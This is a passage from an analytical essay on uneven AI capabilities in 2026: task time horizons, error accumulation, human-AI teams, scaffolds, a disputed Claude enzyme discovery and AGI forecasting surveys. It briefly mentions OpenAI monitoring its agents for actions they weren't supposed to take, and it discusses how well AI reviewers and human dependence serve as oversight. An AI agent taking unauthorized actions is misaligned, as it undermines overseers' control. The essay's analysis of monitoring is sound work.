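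The models did worse on tasks that need judgment, such as designing new tests for AI and scoring philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. METR's staff design such tests for a living, so they are demanding judges, and many people's designs would probably fail too. The philosophy result is harder to explain away, because it compares the models directly with people on a task that doesn't take weeks.

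### Research work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can check the benchmark against their own work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

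In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were about as good at real research as the best models had been at benchmark tasks of the same length 14 months earlier. The comparison is with GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks in August 2025.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is much larger than this. He compared 80% horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He estimated recent models' benchmark horizons by converting their Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's units. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also put the benchmark horizon of the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By those ratios, agents could complete only about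 12 minutes' worth of human work at OpenAI, and 9 at Google, with 80% reliability.

Part of this gap exists because METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, while a company would naturally count the hours its own staff need. If staff who know the project would need a fifth of a newcomer's time, a task that METR rates at 40 hours would take them eight. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from another index, not measured directly.

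An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because it lacks access to a file or because the instructions leave out something essential. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics have raised. Suppose a share $u$ of all tasks is impossible, whatever their length. The overall success rate is then

$$(1-u)\,p(t)$$

Suppose a model's 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 15% of all the tasks are impossible, its measured 80% horizon shrinks to a fifth of its true length, because the model has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to score 80% overall. If 19% are impossible, the measured horizon shrinks about 32-fold, which is nearly the whole gap that Naam found at OpenAI. At 20%, the measured horizon disappears, even if the model completes every possible task.

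This only partly defends the benchmark. Under the same assumptions, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. That rate would fall to OpenAI's 46% only if about half of the tasks were impossible, which is hard to believe of work that researchers chose to hand over. Naam is right that a week-long benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much research an agent can do alone.

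He is less convincing when he says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests otherwise. On the same curve, that rise means the 50% horizon became about 3.4 times as long in seven months, doubling every four months. METR's trend would have made it 3.8 times as long.

This estimate relies on two figures from one company, and the tasks may have changed between the two. As the agents improved, researchers could have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or learned which tasks to keep for themselves. If performance on real work keeps improving at the benchmark's pace, though, the gap amounts to a delay of a little over a year.

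### Work to an employee's standard

Epoch AI's workplace test covers regular staff tasks such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the criteria they met may be the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

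*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test useful, but it also leaves the tasks that AI tends to fail.

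A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' essay cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or unusable files. The completion rates are for 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how many projects the models of late 2026 could complete.

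Running a business would test whether an AI can make connected decisions over months, with customers judging the results. Mollick stopped his test of Claude Fable 5.2 before the model's newsletter launched, so the test covers only the planning. Wong's simulated company tests whether agents can handle interruptions and work with colleagues, but each simulation ends after a nine-hour day.

### How errors accumulate

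The objection from Goldfeder and colleagues that errors accumulate over long tasks also appears in Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has these chances of completing 100 and 500 steps:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad 0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

The agent finishes the shorter job about 37% of the time and the longer one about 0.7% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they notice and fix many of them, which is how they finish long projects. An agent that does the same has a much better chance of finishing.

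| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Fixing nine out of ten errors helps an agent as much as making only a tenth as many. A small improvement in an agent's ability to check its work can therefore make a long project possible, as long as the agent notices its errors before they do permanent damage.

The calculation also gives some force to an objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that METR's headline figure counts success only half the time. If lasting errors occur at a constant rate, the longest task that a model completes with probability $p$ is

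$$t_p = h\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

If an AI is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to nearly 13 hours at 80% but only 35 minutes at 99%. A bank that needed 99% reliability would care much more about the 35-minute figure. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

But random errors explain only some of the measured failures. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance on every task and failures were random, it would fail all six attempts only

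$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

of the time. Most of the tasks that it always failed must have required something it couldn't do, so another attempt wouldn't have helped.

The office simulation by Barres and colleagues shows a similar mixture. The best agent got half of the workdays right on all three tries and 16% wrong on all three. If every workday were equally hard, getting half of them right on all three tries would imply a 79% chance of success on each try, and the agent would fail all three tries on fewer than 1% of workdays. The failures on the 34% of workdays with mixed results look like slips, while those on most of the 16% look like a missing ability.

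Poor judgment can ruin a project even when everything else goes well. An agent that carries out 499 steps perfectly but has only a 20% chance of making the right decision at the remaining one completes the job only 20% of the time. Poor judgment can also spoil work without any single step going wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, yet it produced a cluttered chart with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

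GPT-6 Astra made both kinds of mistake in one of Epoch's experiments. It set the limit on text output too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. That was an ordinary slip, which Astra could have repaired in a minute. But it then made an error of judgment by treating the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The table's repair rates rest on the assumption that an agent can recognise an error when it sees one, which Astra failed to do here.

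The effect of missing memory is harder to see in these results because most of the tests start afresh with each task. *Continual Learning Bench* still provides the clearest evidence, as its agents often stuck to an early mistake despite having a notepad and getting feedback. Missing memory may also help explain OpenAI's 25% success rate for code that serves models. A good engineer has spent months learning how a company's systems fit together, while an agent may have to work it out again for every task. But there are other possible explanations, such as stricter standards for code that many users depend on, and OpenAI's figures don't separate them.

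### Whether the problem is length, feedback or learning

AI has completed some very long tasks. Cotra mentions a web browser, a compiler for the programming language C and a new version of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. None was perfect, but the agents did better than their time horizons had suggested. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, though the network had no active defenders.

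AI also fails at some short tasks, such as scoring an argument or making coffee. METR mentions an OpenAI test on paid software jobs in which the models' success rate didn't correlate with the jobs' pay. Pay should roughly reflect how many hours a job takes, so this is evidence that length alone doesn't make software work hard for AI. However, METR couldn't explain the result, and its own tasks get harder for models as they get longer.

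Long projects may require no ability beyond those needed for shorter ones. Cotra observes that several people couldn't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. A month of work on an online shop is easier to divide, and work that takes several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If every long project could be divided into short enough tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, and everyone involved benefits from understanding the whole project.

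Slow or unclear feedback explains the pattern better than project length does. The agents could test whether the browser and the compiler behaved as required, and an agent trying to get into a network soon finds out whether it has succeeded. But a researcher may not find out for months whether a new evaluation is useful. Companies can also train models more easily on work with clear feedback, such as mathematics.

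But tasks with clear feedback usually have clear instructions too, so the successes don't show how much each one helped. Cotra calls the browser and the compiler "very well-specified" tasks. An agent might do badly on a vague task even with constant feedback, because it has misunderstood what the person wants. The difference matters because a manager can often write better instructions but still has to wait for next year's sales figures.

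AI therefore lags at long projects mainly in its judgment when feedback is poor, and this lag may be shrinking quickly. It is still unclear whether AI also lags in learning. METR deliberately chose tasks that need no previous experience of a project, which is fair to both people and models, so its time horizons don't measure whether an agent would be better in its third month at a company than on its first day.

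## Whether people and software scaffolds can supply the missing agency

On a long project, a person can choose the goal, remember what happened last month and decide which results to trust, while the AI does the parts it does better than people. A software scaffold can take over some of the person's jobs. If this help works well enough, AI could have superhuman effects on work that it still couldn't manage by itself.

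### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program during the game. He hoped that combining human strategy with computer calculation would produce better chess than anyone had seen. In the first match, in León in June 1998, the programs cancelled much of his advantage, and he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers.

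Later tournaments let players form teams and use any help they liked. In 2005, two American amateurs using chess software won one of these ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In the same year Arno Nickel, a correspondence player who used chess programs, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never rose above 2128, which is hundreds of points below a typical grandmaster's. He and the amateurs mostly contributed skill at deciding which moves the programs should examine and which program to trust.

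This advantage faded as the programs improved. By 2013, Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much benefit from adding a person. At a 2017 tournament open to both programs and human-computer teams, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third. Kasparov still believed that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers, and one tournament isn't enough to prove him wrong. But in under 20 years, people had gone from adding a lot to adding little or nothing.

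### When teams beat their better half

Chess might be unusual, so it helps to look at many tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 106 experiments that had each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than the person alone, which the paper calls augmentation, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. They therefore fell short of synergy, which requires doing better than both.

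Teams of people and AI tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%.

A small model shows why. Suppose the AI is right a share $a$ of the time, and its partner corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes but spoils a share $s$ of its right answers. The team is right with probability

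$$a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

which is better than the AI alone only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an AI is right 73% of the time, its human partner has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer, or the pair will do worse than the AI alone. The people who identified birds met this threshold, but the people who judged hotel reviews didn't. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be at least 99, which is roughly the situation grandmasters ended up in with chess engines.

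The result is less discouraging for long projects than it looks. In much of the research that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI suggested a decision and a person accepted or rejected it, and all of the research predates the agents of 2026. On a long project, the person and the AI can do different parts of the work. If the AI makes a certain kind of decision well only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.25, so even an error-prone partner helps. Alpöge, for example, helped Claude with the Riemann hypothesis by choosing the approach and leaving most of the technical work to Claude.

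There is little newer evidence on such divisions of labour. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. Over 20% of the designs worked, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90%. Anthropic expects that expert designers guiding Claude along the way would get better results. That is plausible, especially for the targets where every design failed, but it remains a prediction.

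### What a scaffold replaces

A scaffold is cheaper than an expert and doesn't sleep. Most scaffolds for long tasks combine several of these parts.

| Part | What a person would otherwise have to do |
|---|---|
| Saved notes and summaries | Remember earlier work |
| A planning agent | Divide up the project and decide what comes next |
| Tools, such as a database program | Carry out routine steps exactly |
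| Reviewing agents, tests or a proof checker | Notice mistakes |
| A loop that restarts the model | Tell it to keep going |
| Many copies of the model | Hire more staff |

Drexler would call most of these "services", and Sumner's translation of Bun used nearly all of them. None of them decides what is worth doing, which a person usually settles in the first instruction.

One well-chosen tool can make AI agents much more accurate. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several agents to collect genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a dedicated program for the retrieval. The agents could evidently work out what to ask for, but they didn't carry out the steps the same way every time, as ordinary software does.

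### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of this kind of help because they think it gives a brittle illusion of general ability. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a missing ability. In the main example, a model can't store long-term memories, so its developers have it read the whole history of a project before each step, and working memory substitutes for long-term memory. In another, a model recalls facts unreliably and looks them up with a search tool instead. Their definition therefore tests each underlying ability separately instead of using broad tasks that a system could pass by compensating.

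The memory workaround gets expensive as a project gets longer. If each step adds $k$ tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it every time, then after $n$ steps it has read about

$$\frac{kn^2}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a job of 1,000 steps takes about 500 million tokens of reading, and a job ten times as long takes 50 billion. Companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which softens the problem. But a model that can hold a million tokens runs out of room at step 1,000 in any case.

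A scaffold can then replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. That saves space but loses details, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. If each summary kept 95% of what the project would later need, only 36% would survive 20 rounds of summarising.

Still, people rely on workarounds too. They write shopping lists and keep diaries because their memories are poor, and nobody thinks an accountant is incompetent for using a calculator. A workaround counts against a system when it can no longer handle the work, as would happen with an agent that has to remember a year of dealings with a client. For a job that takes a day, the workaround may not matter at all.

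### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 offers an unusually direct measurement of what a scaffold adds. It is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs it, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, achieved with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%.

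ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts the record when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that fixing two problems in the standard software nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

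| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The table doesn't support the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the setup was responsible for Astra's high score, because the older model had the same kind of setup and got only 38.3%. Changing both the model and the setup adds about 87 points. The setup contributes 25 of them if we change it before the model and 37 if we change it afterwards, so its share is either 29% or 43%. Neither figure is the correct one, because the better model also makes better use of its memory. The split is even rougher because the two models played different games.

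Results from Strands Agents, a company that makes scaffolds, suggest that scaffolds can supply a larger share of the missing agency. Strands reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. But the two scores may come from different sets of games, and Strands has an obvious interest in the result.

The adapted setup allows a fairer comparison with people, because the people who played the games kept their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels, so it was superhuman, compared with an ordinary person, at learning small unfamiliar games.

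The adapted setup stores information for Astra but contains no hints about the games and does none of the reasoning, so the ability it reveals is mostly Astra's own. Astra's scores at different reasoning effort settings fit this. They ranged only from 96.7 to 99.9% in the adapted setup, even with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 17.5 to 62.7% in the standard setup, perhaps because Astra spent much of its effort there rediscovering what it had already worked out.

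But the standard setup also measures a real skill, which is knowing what to write down. Someone who returns to a project after a year depends on their own notes. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. It doesn't consider Astra an AGI based on either score, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear endings.

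### Searching DNA databases with 949 agent sessions

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that came from testing a scaffold on real science. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria use them partly to defend themselves against viruses. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why new kinds are hard to find in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary software can search billions of sequences, but only for features someone has specified. An expert might notice something odd that nobody thought to specify, but can't read that many sequences.

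*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 one brief: to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

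The best find came from outside the main line of work. An agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

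People dispute how much of this work Claude did, and Anthropic's own statements differ. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its scientists with "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares this with the technical report, which says that the search ran without human intervention but "the authors directed the analysis" that followed. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely" by Claude.

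Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, had another objection. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had trained newer models on it. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them, but no public evidence settles the matter.

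Other biologists questioned whether it was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, cites Lucas Harrington's argument that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. The article itself accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work.

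Judging by the technical report, people supplied most of the long-horizon agency. They chose the enzymes and the database, reviewed the agents' reports, directed the later analysis and did the experiments. The agents worked for less than a day in the middle of a longer project, but no person could have done as much in that time. At ten minutes per group, one biologist would need nearly 17 years of full-time work to look at 200,000 groups of enzymes.

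### The limits of outside help

A small team could read the agents' 19 reports in a day or two, but if they had written 19,000, most would have gone unread. Faster AI makes human attention scarcer in any field where people have to check the results. A mathematician who spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would need almost 14 years. Supervising agents is also expensive. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has been spending over \$500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for actions its agents weren't supposed to take.

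More reviewers won't help if people can't judge the work. Grandmasters had this problem when chess programs began to play sound moves that looked wrong. The result of a chess game eventually shows who was right, but many fields have no comparable test. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could hardly tell an AI's true claims from its false ones, so they would have been poor supervisors of its accuracy.

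Companies can have AI check AI instead, as Anthropic did with its reviewing agents. This works best if the reviewers make different mistakes from the writers. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, three reviewers will together miss only 0.8%. But if half of the errors each reviewer misses are missed by all of them, at least 10% will get through no matter how many reviewers there are. Copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors because they have the same weights, so a different model or a test that doesn't use AI is a better check.

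As in mathematics, scaffolds get their best results on work that something outside the model can check. A scaffold for running a school or negotiating a treaty could have the same notes, planners and reviewers, but nobody could run the plan 50 times and keep the version that worked.

Memory from a scaffold may not carry over well to other tasks either. GPT-6 Astra needed little more than its saved reasoning to master ARC-AGI-3. On *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement with its whole history in context. Sonnet is a weaker model, so this isn't a clean comparison. But remembering a game for an hour is also a much smaller problem than learning from experience which habits to change.

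### Large effects from dependent systems

A system can therefore be superhuman at part of a project, depend on people for the rest, and greatly change the result. The benefits so far include new theorems and a year's programming in 11 days. The person who supplies the missing agency can also use the system for harm, or show that harm is possible. Bot Mutiny reports that someone at Princeton used public records and an AI coding agent that cost \$20 to work out the order in which people in Georgia had cast 1.52 million supposedly secret ballots. The state's election board called an emergency meeting. The agent didn't need the ability to plan a campaign against an election, because a person had already decided what to look for.

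An AI system that depends on people gives them some control, since they can stop supplying goals or refuse to act on its results. This is weak protection against someone who wants to cause harm, and it may not last. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup eleven weeks after its predecessor scored 62.7%, so it already needed a little less help than the earlier model.

Whether the help comes from software or from people also affects when AGI arrives. A scaffold is software, so it is reasonable to count it as part of the AI. If a scaffold ever supplied all of the missing agency, the model and scaffold together would be an AGI, even though the model alone wasn't. A team of people and AI can't count as an AGI, however much it achieves, because the people already have the abilities that the AI lacks.

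## What uneven ability does to timeline forecasts

Most published forecasts leave out teams of people and AI, because forecasters usually ask when machines will manage without people. They also tend to ask first about human-level AI and then, assuming it exists, about superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to far surpass people at the most important work while still failing at other work has no way to say so.

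### Questions that assume the order

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They told respondents to assume that roughly human-level AI would exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years "thereafter", and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Respondents who thought such a machine might arrive before human-level AI had to answer as if it would arrive after.

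In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), and the median answers were 10% and 60%.

In December 2021, a user called casens asked on the public forecasting website Metaculus how many months would pass between a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligence. The median answer was 42.2 months in November 2024, 32.6 in October 2025 and 28.1 in the second half of 2026. The 2026 forecast is very uncertain, with its middle half running from about 8 months to nearly ten years.

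The answer scale for *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* starts at "under 0.033 months", or about a day. People who expect superintelligence first have to pick this answer, and so do people who expect it within about a day of weak AGI. When 320 people had answered, this answer had 1.2% of the probability.

This is defensible if superintelligence includes AGI by definition, because the gap then can't be negative. A related question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), starts its scale at the same point, but that choice is harder to defend because the question asks about a superintelligent "oracle". An oracle only has to answer questions, so it might not need long-horizon agency and could plausibly arrive before AGI.

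Metaculus also has two AGI forecasts, with 2026 medians of September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for a "general" one. Adding the forecast gap of 28.1 months to the earlier date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the general AI. Forecasters probably didn't intend this order, since medians don't add up exactly and only 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI. But it shows how easily the order can depend on which definition of AGI someone uses.

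### A gap of minus four years

Suppose a forecaster's median date is 2028 for AI that breaks into computer networks better than the best human teams, and 2032 for AI that is at human level on every ability. The first of these could be decisive in a conflict, whatever else the AI can't do. Measured from AGI, it arrives after

$$2028 - 2032 = -4 \text{ years}$$

Nobody can enter that on a scale that starts at zero.

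If she answers anyway, her disagreement may not be visible in her number. Suppose her forecast for the gap is a normal distribution with a mean of −4 years and a standard deviation of 4 years. She then sees an 84% chance that the decisive ability comes before AGI. If she answers only for the other 16% of cases, her median is about 20 months. That looks like an ordinary forecast, slightly more aggressive than the Metaculus one, although she thinks the assumed order is probably wrong. Asking her for the two dates separately would avoid the problem.

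The two dates can be far apart even if no ability is especially hard. Let $s_i$ be the date when AI surpasses the best people at ability $i$, and $h_i$ the date when it reaches human level at it. Then

$$t_{\text{first superhuman}} = \min_i s_i \qquad t_{\text{human level on all}} = \max_i h_i$$

Adding an ability to the list can only make the date when AI masters at least one of them earlier and the date when it masters all of them later. Suppose there are ten abilities and AI has an even chance of mastering each by 2030. If the ten are independent, AI has a 99.9% chance of mastering at least one by then and a 0.1% chance of mastering them all. If they always arrive together, both chances are 50%. Real abilities are somewhere between these two cases, so a forecast for "AI" in general is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which abilities it covers and whether AI must master one or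 all of them.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

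The 69-year gap between the dates is very odd, because jobs consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the later date as including the time businesses take to adopt AI. But both questions included the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored this, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested in an earlier version of the paper. Another possible cause is that only the people asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated, before they gave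 a date. The date for "everything" depends on the hardest item, and a person who has just thought of a hard item will probably give a later date.

Even the format of the question changed the forecasts a great deal. Researchers who gave a probability for each of several years put human-level performance on every task 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away.

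The survey also asked about 39 individual tasks, and about 250 researchers answered for each. These are some of the dates by which they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each task.

| Milestone | Years from 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
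| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 24 | 2047 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 93 | 2116 |

Researchers therefore expected AI to reach human level at every task three years before it could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Instead, the mathematical result came first, in 2026, 24 years earlier than they expected. The Riemann proof isn't a perfect test of the forecast, because Alpöge steered the work, while the survey was about what AI could do. But OpenAI's model produced most of its October results from a single prompt, and top journals would surely have published some of them.

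The researchers' ideas about jobs have become dated in the same way. They most often named computing and mathematics occupations as likely to be among the last that machines could take over, with 91 answers, compared with 49 for management.

Few people foresaw the proofs, so it would be unfair to blame the forecasters for missing them. The bigger problem for later forecasts is that a single date for human-level ability on every task didn't show which abilities would come early. Someone planning around 2047 would have had no reason to expect a superhuman mathematician in 2026.

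### Newer surveys

Expert forecasts for AGI have moved from mid-century towards the near term over the past five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its monthly panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

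The late date has a lot to do with a demanding definition. The AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The forecast is also for when most of the panel will agree that such an AI exists, which could be later than when it exists. (A footnote in the same report describes a different test, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

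The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. To find the date by which agreement is as likely as not, we need the point where

$$0.8 \times F(t) = 0.5$$

where $F(t)$ is the chance of agreement by year $t$, given that it comes before 2100. $F$ has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% in 2050 and their 75% in 2065. That makes the date about 2057. Combining medians like this is rough, but anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' date for AGI has dropped a condition worth several years.

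The panel's forecasts for particular abilities have been less accurate. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). This happened about a year later. In spring 2026 the median expert expected a model to be able to complete eight-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% reliability in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. By Naam's conversion, the best model available on 1 September 2026 could already complete 26.7-hour tasks.

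These results don't refute the 2050 date. An expert could have predicted all of them and still believe that some occupation will remain beyond AI's abilities for decades. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to beat top experts at virtually everything within a few years. They disagree with that expert about when AI will gain the slowest abilities, and results about the fastest ones do little to settle that disagreement.

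### OpenAI's five levels

Companies use sequences of milestones too. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was tracking its progress towards human-level AI with five levels:

1. AI that can hold a conversation
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools
3. Agents that can act on their own
4. AI that comes up with innovations
5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation

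The AI policy researcher David Manheim objected that these are different things an AI might do, not levels, and he saw no reason to expect them in this order. Many people act independently but can't reason like someone with a doctorate, and organisations run grocery stores and taxi companies without employing anyone with a doctorate. He thought AI might well innovate before it could work independently for several days, which would make it level 4 but not level 3.

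He also thought the scale was misnamed, because its top levels describe what Bostrom defines as superintelligence. A system that does the work of a large organisation is already more capable than any individual.

The results of 2026 largely support his view of the order. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 open mathematical problems in the same month that the company's agents failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. The mathematical work counts as innovation. If the agents were already good enough to count as level 3, reaching that level would indicate very little about what they can do alone.

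### Replacing the single date

Researchers have proposed several ways to describe progress without a single date for AGI.

*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers first presented in 2023, rates a system's performance by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. It has separate columns for narrow and general systems, so AlphaFold can be at the top of the narrow column without being close to AGI. A forecaster could give a separate date for each column, which solves the negative gap problem. But the narrow column gives superhuman chess and superhuman mathematics the same rating, even though superhuman chess matters much less.

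A jaggedness profile keeps the abilities apart. Morris and colleagues measure each one in standard deviations from the human average, then calculate a single index of how uneven the profile is:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

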